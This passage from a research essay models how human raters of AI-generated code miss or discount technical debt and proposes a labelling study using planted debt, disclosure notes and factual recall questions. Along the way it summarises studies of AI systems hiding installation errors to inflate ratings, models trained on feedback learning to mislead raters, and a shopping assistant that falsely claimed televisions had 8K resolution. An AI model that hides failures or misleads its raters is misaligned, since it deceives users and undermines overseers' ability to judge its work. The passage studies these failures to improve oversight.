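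The line between misjudging a cost and missing it is less clear in another version of their model, where the future consists of N separate parts and a person thinks of only n of them, so the as-if weight is n/N. A rater who sees a duplicated function may think of only two of its ten consequences, such as fixing a bug twice, so her weight is again 0.2. She has noticed the debt if we count it as one cost, but missed most of it if we count each consequence separately. If she can handle only a fixed number of mental steps, and more distant consequences each take more steps, she will also think of fewer consequences at longer delays.

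### Experience, thinking time and commitment

If people underweight the future because they forecast it badly, they should look more patient when their forecasts improve. Expertise and more time to think should help, while distraction should make people look less patient. Someone's true time preference should not change merely because she learns what will happen.

Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which people divided an unpleasant task between now and later. People who had an hour to think first chose more patiently than people who decided at once. Gabaix and Laibson say the first group's discount rate was 16 percentage points higher, but a higher rate would mean less patience, so they probably mean the discount factor.

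The hour's wait had little effect on decisions about anything other than the task. Better forecasting explains this more naturally than a general improvement in self-control, though waiting might also help people resist temptation. Among those who had to wait, people who were better at processing information were also relatively more patient.

Other evidence is consistent with the model but leaves more room for rival explanations:

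- **Information:** Liebman and Luttmer taught older workers how delaying retirement would raise their Social Security payments. A year later, their labour supply was four percentage points higher. As in the experiments with shoppers, the lesson may have worked partly as a reminder.
- **Stakes:** Gershman and Bhui found less discounting when more was at stake, which would give people a reason to make a more careful forecast.
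- **Familiarity:** Blanchard and Hayden found that monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the same choice took the form of foraging.
- **Intelligence:** People with higher IQ scores tend to have lower measured discount rates. They may forecast better, but they could also simply be more patient.

The model also predicts that people will not pay to limit their own future choices. Suppose a quick fix gives a benefit of 10 immediately, and a sound design gives 15 a year later. With a = 1, a forecaster who decides today values the design at 7.5 and takes the quick fix. If both benefits are ten years further away, she values the fix at 10/11 (about 0.91) and the design at 15/12 (1.25), so she prefers the design. She will probably change her mind when the time comes, but she has no reason to prevent that, because she expects to know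 more by then.

Someone with present bias, who gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, may want to commit herself in advance if she recognises the problem. Most experiments have found only weak demand for such commitments and little willingness to pay for them. This is limited evidence against present bias, because people who don't foresee their own change of mind won't seek commitment either. People who discount at a constant rate also won't seek it, since their plans don't change. Gabaix and Laibson therefore put more weight on how people change with experience. A present-biased person may learn to want commitment, while a forecaster's apparent discounting shrinks.

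#### Choices with more to think about

More complicated choices may also make people appear impatient. Gabaix and Laibson cite Enke and Graeber, whose work on people who are unsure how to treat the length of a delay offers an explanation for why people discount more in total when a long delay is divided into shorter ones. The forecaster, by contrast, knows how long the delay is but is unsure how much the outcome will matter.

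In *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, Wang (2026) proposes that a person divides a limited amount of attention among the rewards in a sequence. Larger rewards get more attention, and rewards that get less attention count for less. If the rewards are equal and the person has no underlying impatience, each of two rewards gets a weight of 1/2, and each of five gets 1/5. Adding three rewards therefore makes the original two count for less, even though their dates have not changed and the person can still see them clearly.

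That would also be noticing something and underweighting it, but Wang's model covers only rewards, so applying it to maintenance costs would extend it. The paper cites eye-tracking experiments by Fisher showing that attention can change choices over time, along with several studies that found only correlations. Most of these experiments and studies used single rewards, so they don't test the claim about longer sequences.

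### Inferring beliefs and discounting together

In reward learning, the restaurant program by Evans and colleagues compares many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs and discounting. It calculates how likely each person would be to walk the observed path, allowing for some random error, and uses Bayes' rule to find which are most probable.

The people who discount give an outcome d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where a higher k means less patience. Some are naive and do not foresee that they will change their minds. A naive person who prefers the vegetarian café takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. A sophisticated person expects this and takes the longer route described earlier.

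Ignorance could also explain either path. Someone might take the long route because they don't know the noodle shop is closed, and the naive person, who passes up a nearer branch of the doughnut shop, may not have known it was open.

A single walk can't show whether the walker was tempted or misinformed, but information about what she knew can. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew which restaurants were open, and showed them two earlier walks that suggested she preferred the café. These people rated temptation highest as an explanation for both paths. Another 71 people saw one of the paths without that background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked these explanations higher. Temptation explains the naive path only if the walker likes the café enough to set out for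 it but not enough to walk past the doughnuts.

Repeated choices can also help. If the walker finds the noodle shop closed on Monday and takes the same long route on Tuesday, she is very unlikely to expect it to be open. In another test, Evans and colleagues showed 50 people three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, even though she went there less often. A version of the program without time-inconsistent planning inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

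Of the 50 human judges, 54% said she preferred the café. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 68%, so opinion may have been evenly split. (The paper gives a margin of 7 points, but that is only about one standard error.) The two percentages also measure different things, because if everyone in a group were 59% sure of the café, they would all choose it.

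This method could still misclassify Gabaix and Laibson's forecaster. It allows for mistakes about whether a restaurant is open, but not for a vague idea of how much someone will enjoy a meal there. Its discount curve, 1/(1 + kd), also has the same form as the forecaster's 1/(1 + at). Unless the method were extended to include noisy forecasts, it would probably classify her as a naive discounter.

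### Raters who see part of what happened

A rater may also be poorly informed because the AI system did some of its work out of sight. Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms beliefs about what might have produced it. She values the observation at the average of those possibilities,

V(o) = Σ B(h | o) × G(h),

where h is something that may have happened, B(h | o) is the probability she gives it, and G(h) is its true value to her. She then prefers observation o to o′ with probability L(V(o) − V(o′)), if we set aside a parameter for how noisy her choices are.

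Unlike the inattentive rater in the earlier example, a patient but poorly informed rater doesn't treat a cost as zero just because she can't see it. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that a program contains a debt with a cost of 3, she marks it down by 0.9. But she also takes 0.9 off a clean program that looks the same to her, so her labels give the AI system no reason to avoid the debt.

In one example, an agent has to install software and can hide any error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and no attempt is worth 0. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that it failed and the agent hid the error. She values this log at −0.5, much better than the −5 she gives a visible failure, so training on her labels can reward hiding errors.

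Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent improves its ratings by making raters overestimate its work more. The agent may also spend too much effort on looking good, which they call overjustification. In their example, the rater would rather not read a long log, but the agent prints one because she might take a short log to mean it had done nothing. They prove that if the observation depends only on what happened, an agent that is best by its ratings but not in reality must show at least one of these behaviours. The result holds when the agent that is really best does not also get the highest possible ratings.

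#### What a correct model of the rater can leave open

An analyst who knows exactly what the rater saw and believed can correct for some of this, but may still not learn everything the rater values. Suppose a log reports a successful installation and looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The rater thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and values the log at 5. From her labels, the analyst can infer only that the values of the two possibilities average 5. Each could be worth 5 to her, or a success without suppressed errors could be worth 10 and a success with them could be worth 0.

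The values could also be reversed, and an agent trained on them would then have a reason to hide errors. All three versions predict the same labels, so collecting more labels won't distinguish them. Lang and colleagues give an exact condition for when this ambiguity disappears. The long-log example meets that condition, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs then cause only small mistakes about her values.

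Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method in four small simulated cases. The standard method failed to find the best behaviour in any of them, and the corrected one found it in three. In the fourth, the ambiguity remained and the agent continued to hide errors. Under the theory, some ambiguity should also have remained in one of the three successes, so they attributed that success to luck.

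A rater's beliefs are also hard to know outside a simulation, since two people may guess differently about the parts of a project they can't see. Lang and colleagues suggest that raters could instead question the AI system about what it did, or that developers could pay for raters to see the whole project in some cases and accept a partial view in the rest. Either would give raters better information before they choose.

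### Rating an output after seeing its outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives raters better information before they provide feedback. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows them a second AI model's prediction of what a user will do after a conversation and how it will turn out.

They tested the method on shopping assistants. In each conversation, a customer chose among three products and had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. For training, a language model served as both the rater and the simulator, producing 10,000 comparisons. When the model gave feedback right after the conversation, training increased customers' immediate satisfaction but led them to make worse purchases. One assistant trained this way claimed that two televisions had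 8K resolution when neither did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use assistants trained with each kind of feedback. The participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and the participants rated the assistant again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
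|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

For usefulness, an unsuitable purchase scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. On average, people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback lowered their rating by about 1.1 points once they knew the outcome, while ratings of the other assistant hardly changed. Immediate ratings gave almost no sign that one assistant was much more useful than the other.

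#### What a change in rating can show

When a person rates the same conversation twice and only her knowledge of the outcome has changed, a difference between the ratings shows that she hadn't expected that outcome. In the shopping study, impatience is unlikely to explain the drop in her rating, because the television either had the right resolution or it didn't, and the assistant may have misled her about it. The drop doesn't show whether she overlooked the risk or considered it and judged it small.

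For a delayed cost, the wording of the simulation matters. If a rater sees the maintenance work as though it had already arrived, the simulation corrects her forecast but also removes the delay, so an impatient rater would change her mind too. To keep the delay, researchers should tell her that the work will be due in two years and ask which program she prefers today.

The next table applies this to the earlier example, where the visible advantage is 1 and the true cost is 3. It shows the share of comparisons in which each rater picks the indebted code, assuming she believes the simulation.

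| Rater | Before the simulation | Told the cost is due in two years | Shown the cost as if due now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 60% | 60% | 12% |
| Unconcerned | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Inattentive | 60% | 12% | 12% |
| Patient but a poor forecaster | 60% | 12% | 12% |

Showing raters a dated outcome therefore distinguishes those who are poorly informed about a cost from those who give it little weight, and moving the date earlier distinguishes impatient raters from unconcerned ones. Neither test distinguishes raters who overlooked the debt from those who noticed it but forecast its effects poorly, although the two groups need different information. Flags collected before the simulation could distinguish them, because the poor forecasters would already have flagged the debt.

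#### When the simulation is wrong

All of this depends on the simulation giving the right cost. If it puts the maintenance cost at 1 when it is really 3, a patient rater who believes it will pick the indebted code 50% of the time instead of 12%. An analyst who knows the true cost and assumes the simulation has fully informed the rater will conclude that D is 1/3. With a two-year delay and a concern weight of 1, that implies a discount rate of about 73%, so the simulation's error makes a patient rater look impatient.

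In the human study, participants learned whether the product met their requirement before rating, so the table for that study shows the benefit of accurate hindsight. The researchers had used the simulator's predictions only earlier, to train the assistant. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator can still be useful for training, because its mistakes do not depend on what the assistant tells the customer. For example, an assistant that exaggerates a television's resolution cannot change the features in the simulator's product list.

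That protection is harder to achieve for code. A simulator has to predict future maintenance from the very program the AI system is being trained to write. The system could learn to write code whose debt the simulator overlooks, much as it might with human evaluators. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many steps, and years of maintenance are such a process.

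### When training makes flaws harder to notice

Even raters who notice most flaws at the start of training may notice fewer by the end. In an early experiment on this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more when they were right. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

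| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model for that task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Lower effort did not seem to be the reason. People spent an average of 558 seconds judging each program from the trained model and 540 seconds on each from the original, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. But the trained model's incorrect programs were more complex and had fewer separate functions, which made them harder to read. Some also passed every test people wrote. The training reward may have encouraged this, because it counted a program as correct if it passed the two easiest tests available, and people tended to write simple tests too.

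These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major bugs that may explain much of the original results. They report that the bugs made the training unrealistic and let the models exploit flaws in the reward very easily. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. The figures above are therefore best read as a history of the concern, not as a measure of how quickly detection falls in practice.

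The noticing probability can fall even if raters' ability and effort stay the same and the AI system hasn't learned to mislead anyone. Suppose half of the flaws in its code are easy to see, and raters notice 80% of these but only 20% of the rest, for an average of 50%. If training removes three-quarters of the easy flaws and none of the hard ones, the code has fewer flaws, but 80% of those that remain are hard to see, so raters notice only 32% on average.

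An analyst who keeps using the old noticing probability will misread the new labels. Suppose p falls from 70.4% to 52.1%, as Wen and colleagues' figures for programs would imply if they were sound. With b = 1, c = 3 and D = 1, patient raters would pick the indebted code 41% of the time, up from 30%. If the analyst still assumes that p is 70.4%, the 41% figure gives D = 0.65, or a discount rate of about 24% a year at a two-year delay. The raters would seem to have become impatient during training, although only how often they noticed the debt had changed.

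## A labelling study with planted debt and rater flags

A labelling project can avoid using an outdated noticing probability, p, by measuring it again at each stage of training. One way is to plant debt in some programs and randomly vary what raters learn about it before they choose. The design below is an illustration based on the model of the two raters. It is not a published method, but researchers have already used most of its parts separately.

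### Planting the flaw

The study starts with two clean programs, A and B, that do the same job. Raters slightly prefer A, perhaps because its output is easier to read, which gives it a visible advantage of b = 1. An engineer then makes a second version of A with technical debt, for example by writing a new date function when the project already has one. The duplicate would count against A by c = 3 if someone noticed it, gave it full weight and had to deal with it at once. The researchers know where the debt is, so they don't need raters or code checkers to find it.

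*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is an OpenAI study of AI critics, which are models that point out errors in other models' work. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one as if they had caught it in code review. The contractors also tested each bug on an AI critic and were supposed to keep only those it missed at least once in three attempts.

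Reviewers from the same pool then examined the altered code without being told about the bugs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than the AI critics.

Those critics are long out of date, but the result for human reviewers is still relevant. Their only task was to list problems, so they had little reason to leave out a serious bug they had seen. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to short reviews, gaps in knowledge of particular libraries, and the difficulty of the bugs. Some reviews may have been short because the reviewers chose to stop looking.

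The planted bugs in the OpenAI study were more severe and harder to catch than natural bugs that raters had previously found in ChatGPT's code. This comparison makes natural bugs look easier to catch than they are, because it includes only those that someone had already caught. Researchers studying technical debt should therefore plant copies of debt that AI systems really produce, and shouldn't assume that their estimate of p applies to other kinds of debt.

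### The two-stage likelihood

In the two-stage model, the probability that a rater picks the indebted program is

P = pL(b − wδ^t c) + (1 − p)L(b).

The noticing probability p belongs to the first stage, and the concern weight w and yearly discount factor δ belong to the second. A label has probability P if the rater picked the indebted program and 1 − P if she picked the clean one. The analyst multiplies these probabilities for all the labels and looks for the values of the unknowns that maximize the product.

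The noticing probability can depend on how visible the debt is. A simple version is

p = L(g₀ + g₁z),

where z is a visibility variable. Suppose z is the number of extra lines of code, in hundreds, with g₀ = 0 and g₁ = −0.43. Raters then notice the debt 50% of the time in the shortest program and 21.6% of the time when it is 300 lines longer.

This helps only if z affects p but not b, c, w or δ. The table shows how four possible variables could fail to meet that condition.

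| Variable | Why it may change p | What else it may change | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the code | There is more to read | Longer code may look more thorough (b) or be harder to maintain (c) | Add the same harmless functions to both programs |
| Position of the debt | Raters may skip the end | Code near the top may seem more important (w) | Move only functions whose order is arbitrary |
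| Time limit | Raters have less time to look | Raters may also miss the visible advantage (b) | Measure b separately under each time limit |
| Rater's experience | Experts recognise more flaws | Experts may care more (w) or be more patient (δ) | Do not use it as a visibility variable |

The concern about experience has some support. In *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, a replication of the study of Greek developers, people with broader professional experience discounted the future less.

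The raters' choices can't separate w from c either, because only their product appears in the formula. A rater with w = 0.5 and c = 3 behaves like one with w = 1 and c = 1.5. The researchers therefore have to get c from another source. They could ask people who will maintain the code to compare the programs, tell them that the debt is due at once, and use the weight they give it as c. In effect, this defines w = 1 as a typical maintainer's level of concern.

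Even a good visibility variable gives only relative values of p, as the example of debt at the top and bottom of a file showed. To find the absolute values, we need a second piece of evidence, and rater flags are an obvious candidate.

### Why voluntary flags can fail

Suppose 1,000 raters compare the program with the planted debt to its clean alternative and can flag any problem they see. Of the 216 who flag the debt, 12% choose the program that contains it, compared with 73% of the 784 who do not flag it. Overall, about 60% of raters choose that program.

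The flags and choices would be the same whether 784 of the 1,000 raters missed the debt or noticed it and did not care. Raters who did not care would also choose the indebted program 73% of the time, and they would have no reason to flag something they did not consider a problem. The figures therefore don't establish that p is 21.6%, even though they match those of the inattentive rater in the earlier example.

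Telling all the raters about the debt would reduce the share choosing the indebted program from 60% to 12% if the 784 raters had missed it, but the share would stay at 60% if they had seen it and did not care.

Flags that raters forget at random are less of a problem. Suppose 432 raters notice the debt and give it full weight, but half of them forget to flag it. There are again 216 flags, but the 784 raters without a flag now include 216 who noticed the debt, so only about 56% of the 784 choose the indebted program. An analyst who knows that b = 1 can tell that this share is too low for all 784 to have missed the debt. The analyst has no such clue when the raters who notice the debt but don't flag it are the ones who don't care about it.

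#### Noticing without objecting

Raters sometimes notice things they don't report at the time. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a trick from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the comparisons, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected, and they were asked to explain why it was better.

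They objected in only 18 of 200 cases, so 91% of the swapped choices went undetected (95% interval 86% to 94%). Eleven people objected at least once, and another nine never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. If Wu had counted only objections, he would have missed nearly half of the people who showed some awareness.

We can't be sure that these nine had noticed at the time, because the questionnaire may have made them reinterpret something that had only seemed odd. If they had noticed, they may have stayed silent to be polite or to finish quickly. Whether they noticed matters to anyone who wants to use silence as evidence that a rater missed something, though Wu argues that it doesn't matter for training, since an unreported swap corrupts the label either way.

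Ordinary accuracy checks may not reveal a problem with the labels either. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels used to train a small reward model, its accuracy on untouched test labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Missed debt could be harder to detect, because raters would probably miss the same kind of debt when they labelled the test pairs.

#### What existing datasets record

Most preference data is little help in telling whether raters missed a hidden cost or noticed it and gave it little weight. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, datasets often include timestamps and sometimes rater identifiers, but they usually don't include time on task or workload.

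Some datasets contain ratings that can partly substitute for flags. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes one in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair separately on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference. The study used only the overall preferences. If a rater considers one response less truthful but prefers it overall, she has evidently noticed a fault and decided that something else outweighs it. It would be useful to ask raters of code a similar question about maintenance.

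Data cleaning can also remove evidence that a rater noticed the debt. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters could mark that neither response was valid. The researchers removed every sample marked this way and, for each remaining sample, kept the three annotations that agreed most. This is a reasonable way to discard careless answers, but it may also discard the annotation of the one rater who spotted a flaw. If five raters each independently have a 21.6% chance of noticing a debt, exactly one of them will notice it in about 41% of pairs.

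Written reasons help only if the raters write them. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) told GPT-4o which response a user had chosen and asked it to explain the choice. Its explanations may be plausible, but they are not evidence of what the user noticed.

### Three randomised groups

To learn what the 784 silent raters knew, the researchers can randomly assign raters to three groups:

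- **Clean:** raters compare programs A and B without any debt.
- **Undisclosed:** raters compare the indebted version of A with B and receive no information about the debt.
- **Disclosed:** raters compare the same two programs as the undisclosed group, but first read a note that describes the debt.

Let P_clean, P_undisclosed and P_disclosed be the shares that choose A. If everyone takes in the note and it changes nothing else, the model gives

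P_clean = L(b)

P_undisclosed = pL(b − Dc) + (1 − p)L(b)

P_disclosed = L(b − Dc).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p × (L(b) − L(b − Dc)). Subtracting the third from the first leaves L(b) − L(b − Dc). Dividing one difference by the other gives

p = (P_clean − P_undisclosed) / (P_clean − P_disclosed).

The numerator is the effect of debt that raters have to find for themselves, and the denominator is the effect of debt that everyone knows about.

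| Raters | Clean | Undisclosed | Disclosed | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive, D = 1 | 73% | 60% | 12% | 0.216 |
| Attentive, D = 0.2 | 73% | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| All notice, but 784 in 1,000 don't care | 73% | 60% | 60% | 1 |

The estimate therefore resolves the ambiguity in the flags. It can't distinguish the last two rows, but a larger debt would, because it would put off raters who give debt a weight of 0.2 and not those who give it no weight.

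Each rater should be in only one group, because a note about debt could make her look for it in later comparisons. The visible advantage must also stay the same when the engineer adds the debt. If the duplicated function made program A look more thorough and raised b to 1.2, the estimate for the inattentive raters would fall from 0.216 to 0.17.

#### How many labels the estimate needs

With 1,000 independent labels per group, the 95% interval for the inattentive raters would be about 0.15 to 0.28. For the attentive raters with D = 0.2, it would be about 0.68 to 1.32, although p can't exceed 1. The debt affects their choices so little that the denominator is only 13 percentage points, so small sampling errors in it change the ratio a lot. Reducing their margin of error to 0.10 would take roughly 10,500 labels per group, so many labels are needed to show that raters who care little about debt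 have noticed it.

#### Raters who differ

When raters differ in both attention and concern, the formula gives an average of p weighted toward those who care more. Suppose half of the raters have D = 1 and notice 40% of debts, and the rest have D = 0.2 and notice 10%. They notice 25% on average, but the estimate would be 35%. This pattern is likely if raters who don't care about debt also choose not to look for it.

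Averages can hide differences among shoppers too. In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones ran an online experiment with 2,998 shoppers and varied the size and visibility of a sales tax. They show that a tax does more economic harm when people differ in how much they underreact to it, so the average response alone isn't enough to calculate the harm.

#### A supermarket precedent

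Economists have used much the same ratio to study sales tax. American shops usually leave this tax off the shelf price and add it at the till. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) put extra tags on about 750 toiletries in a Californian supermarket for three weeks to show the price with the 7.375% tax included. Sales of these products fell by 7.6% compared with similar products and other shops.

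For comparison, they estimated from ordinary price changes that a price rise of 7.375% would have reduced sales by about 11.7%. The tags had about 65% of that effect, which suggests that shoppers normally took only 35% of the tax into account.

The rater formula takes the same form if we calculate the share of debts that raters miss:

1 − p = (P_undisclosed − P_disclosed) / (P_clean − P_disclosed).

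For the inattentive raters, this is 48 points divided by 61, or 78%. Both formulas divide the effect of disclosure by the effect of a cost that everyone notices. Chetty and colleagues could measure the second effect without the tags, because shoppers already see ordinary price changes. The rater study has to use the note to measure it, so it depends more heavily on the assumption that the note only informs raters.

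Shoppers generally knew about the tax. In a separate survey, the median shopper correctly said whether it applied for seven of eight products. Similarly, a rater may know that duplicated code causes trouble and still not think of it while comparing two programs.

### When the note does more than inform

A note about technical debt may suggest to raters that they should care about it. Take the attentive raters who always notice the debt and give it a weight of 0.2. If the note raises their weight to 0.5, the share choosing the indebted program falls to L(1 − 1.5), or 38%. The estimate becomes

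(0.731 − 0.599) / (0.731 − 0.378) = 0.37.

The researchers would conclude that raters missed 63% of debts, when in fact they had missed none.

Chetty and colleagues had a similar worry, because 750 new tags might have put shoppers off for reasons unrelated to tax. They acknowledge that the experiment could not separate this from the effect of showing the tax, so they also compared two American taxes on beer, one included in the shelf price and one added at the till. In their basic comparison, a 1% price increase from the shelf-price tax reduced consumption by 0.87%, while the same increase from the till tax reduced it by 0.20%. The till tax also applies to many other goods, but they calculated that this explains only part of the difference.

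A labelling study can reduce the problem by giving all three groups a note of the same length and tone. The clean and undisclosed groups could read an irrelevant fact about the programs, such as their Python version. The disclosed group's note should state where the duplicate is and what it repeats, without calling it bad or asking raters to consider it.

Raters may also skip the note, which causes the opposite problem. Before their supermarket experiment, Chetty and colleagues asked students to work out the total bill for two products. With ordinary price tags, 18% gave a total close to the price with tax, compared with 75% with the new tags. If only 75% of the inattentive raters read a note about debt, and the rest noticed the debt at their usual rate, the estimate of p would be 0.27 instead of 0.216. A short quiz about the note would show whether people had read it, as long as every group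 took a quiz.

Researchers also have to decide whether the note should say how much work the debt will cause. If it does, a rater who saw the debt but underestimated that work will change her mind, and the formula will count her as having missed the debt. To separate poor forecasting from a failure to notice, researchers could use two versions of the note, one that only identifies the duplicate and one that also gives the expected days of work.

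#### Notes that may be wrong

Labelling projects don't know in advance where natural flaws are, so they may use AI critics to write the notes. McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", ran a critic on them, and asked people to recheck the answers in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, people agreed that the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critic's help, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

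The gap suggests the critic helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. However, the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, so those answers may have been worse to begin with. The critic may also have persuaded people to take minor faults more seriously.

In another part of the study, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs passed its tests and which failed. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices, apparently because the critics of the time couldn't find the bugs in such hard problems. Planted debt avoids this problem because the engineer who added it can write an accurate note.

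### A question after the choice

The researchers can also check what raters noticed by asking a neutral question, which doesn't depend on how the note changes people's choices. After a rater's last comparison, they close the code and ask which problems, if any, either program contained. The answer options might include a duplicated function, an unused variable, an unchecked input, "none of these" and "not sure". Everyone sees the same options, and a small bonus for a correct answer gives raters a reason to report the duplicate even if they don't care about it.

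Some people will say they saw a duplicate when there was none. McAleese and colleagues found a similar trade-off with AI critics, since those that caught more real bugs also tended to invent more. The clean group's answers measure this false-alarm rate, f. The disclosed group's answers show how often people who know about the debt report it, r. If h is the share who report it in the undisclosed group, then

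h = pr + (1 − p)f,

and therefore

p = (h − f) / (r − f).

Suppose 10% of the clean group, 90% of the disclosed group and 27.3% of the undisclosed group report a duplicate. The estimate of p is then (0.273 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or about 21.6%. Ignoring false alarms would put p at 27.3%.

This estimate also helps researchers detect bias from a persuasive note. If the note raised attentive raters' weight from 0.2 to 0.5, their choices would suggest that they noticed 37% of debts. But 90% of them would report the duplicate whether or not they had read the note, so the estimate from the question would be 1. The researchers could tell from the gap between the two estimates that the note had probably changed how much raters cared.

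The question also has a weakness, because a note may make the duplicate easier to remember. If inattentive raters who found the debt on their own later reported it only 70% of the time, the estimate from the question would fall to 0.16. A result below the estimate from choices therefore suggests forgetting, and a result above it suggests persuasion. If both happen, they may be hard to tell apart.

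#### Why the question should be about facts

People often give unreliable accounts of why they made a choice. In Wu's experiment, 42 of the 200 explanations that people wrote after a swap fitted the response they had rejected. One person had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus became linked with Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer in its place, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate". This is another reason to ask raters which flaws they saw rather than why they chose a response.

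Another 69 explanations fitted the response the person had originally chosen, even though the person did not object to the swap. Some people had evidently kept information they didn't report directly, so asking a factual question may reveal more than asking for objections. In 18 other explanations, people identified the swap, and the rest were too vague to classify.

Wu's 91% does not estimate how often raters miss flaws. His participants saw only one of the two responses when they wrote their explanation, whereas professional labelling platforms often keep both on the screen. Language models also initially sorted the explanations, although Wu reports a manual check of the results.

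An AI judge's account of its own choice can be unreliable too. Wu falsely told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only the earlier choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. Developers who use AI judges should therefore test what the judges notice in the same way, with planted flaws and clean controls.

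#### Why consistency is not enough

Researchers can also show raters the same pair twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend checking whether raters give the same answer on different days, with different wording or with the options in a different order. In two existing datasets, inconsistent answers did not average out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful.

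Such checks can identify people who answer almost at random but can't show whether a consistent rater has noticed the debt. A rater who always misses it chooses the indebted program 73% of the time, so two of her answers agree about 61% of the time. The attentive rater with D = 0.2 chooses it 60% of the time, and her answers agree only 52% of the time. Selecting the more consistent of the two would therefore favor the rater who misses every debt.

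Ghafouri and colleagues describe a related limit of consistency checks. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent even if the researchers meant something else.

### Varying the delay

Once the researchers know how much weight informed raters give the debt, they can change the date in the note to separate how much raters care about the cost from how much less weight they give it because it comes later. They tell raters in the disclosed group, at random, that the maintenance work will fall due in either one year or two. All of these raters know about the debt, so the date can't affect whether they notice it.

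Suppose 45% choose the indebted program when the work is due in one year and 51% when it is due in two. L(−0.2) is 45%, so the debt must outweigh the visible advantage of 1 by 0.2. It therefore counts as 1.2, and dividing by c = 3 gives D = 0.4. The same calculation for 51% gives a debt that counts as 0.96, or D = 0.32. Since D = wδ^t,

wδ = 0.40 and wδ² = 0.32.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives δ = 0.8, a discount rate of 25% a year. The concern weight is then w = 0.40/0.8 = 0.5. These raters are somewhat impatient, and they would give the debt only half its full weight even if it were due at once. An analyst who assumed w = 1 would infer from the two-year figure that δ = √0.32, or about 0.57, which is a discount rate of about 77% a year.

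The estimate of δ depends on a difference of only six percentage points. With 1,000 labels for each delay and 1,000 for the clean pair, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.68 to 0.95, or discount rates of about 6% to 48%. A wider gap between the dates would narrow the interval, and telling some raters that the work is due at once would give a direct estimate of w.

#### Keeping everything but the date fixed

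A distant date may also make raters doubt that the work will ever be necessary, because the company might abandon the project first. Becker and colleagues tried to limit this doubt in their questionnaire by giving an exact probability that the investment would save time. A note about debt could state that the team has already scheduled the work, and it should give the number of days required, so that a rater who misjudges how long the work will take isn't mistaken for an impatient one.

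Becker and colleagues asked each developer about every project length in turn and pointed out that only the time frame differed. That makes it easy to compare one person's answers, but it may also encourage people to change their answer each time. Giving each rater only one delay avoids this but requires more raters.

Their results are also a reason to use more than two delays. For most of the developers, the yearly discount rate fell as the project became longer, and by ten years almost everyone's rate was low. Becker and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that explained such a pattern by how people perceive time, since a wait twice as long did not feel twice as long to them. If raters do the same, no single value of δ will describe them.

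A third delay can test for this. With δ = 0.8 and w = 0.5, a debt due in ten years has a weight of only 0.05, and 70% of raters should choose the indebted program. Weights of 0.4 and 0.32 would also fit a hyperbolic curve, w/(1 + at), with w = 0.53 and a = 1/3. On that curve, the ten-year weight is 0.12, and 65% of raters should choose the indebted program. The two predictions differ by less than two points at four years, so a ten-year delay is much more informative.

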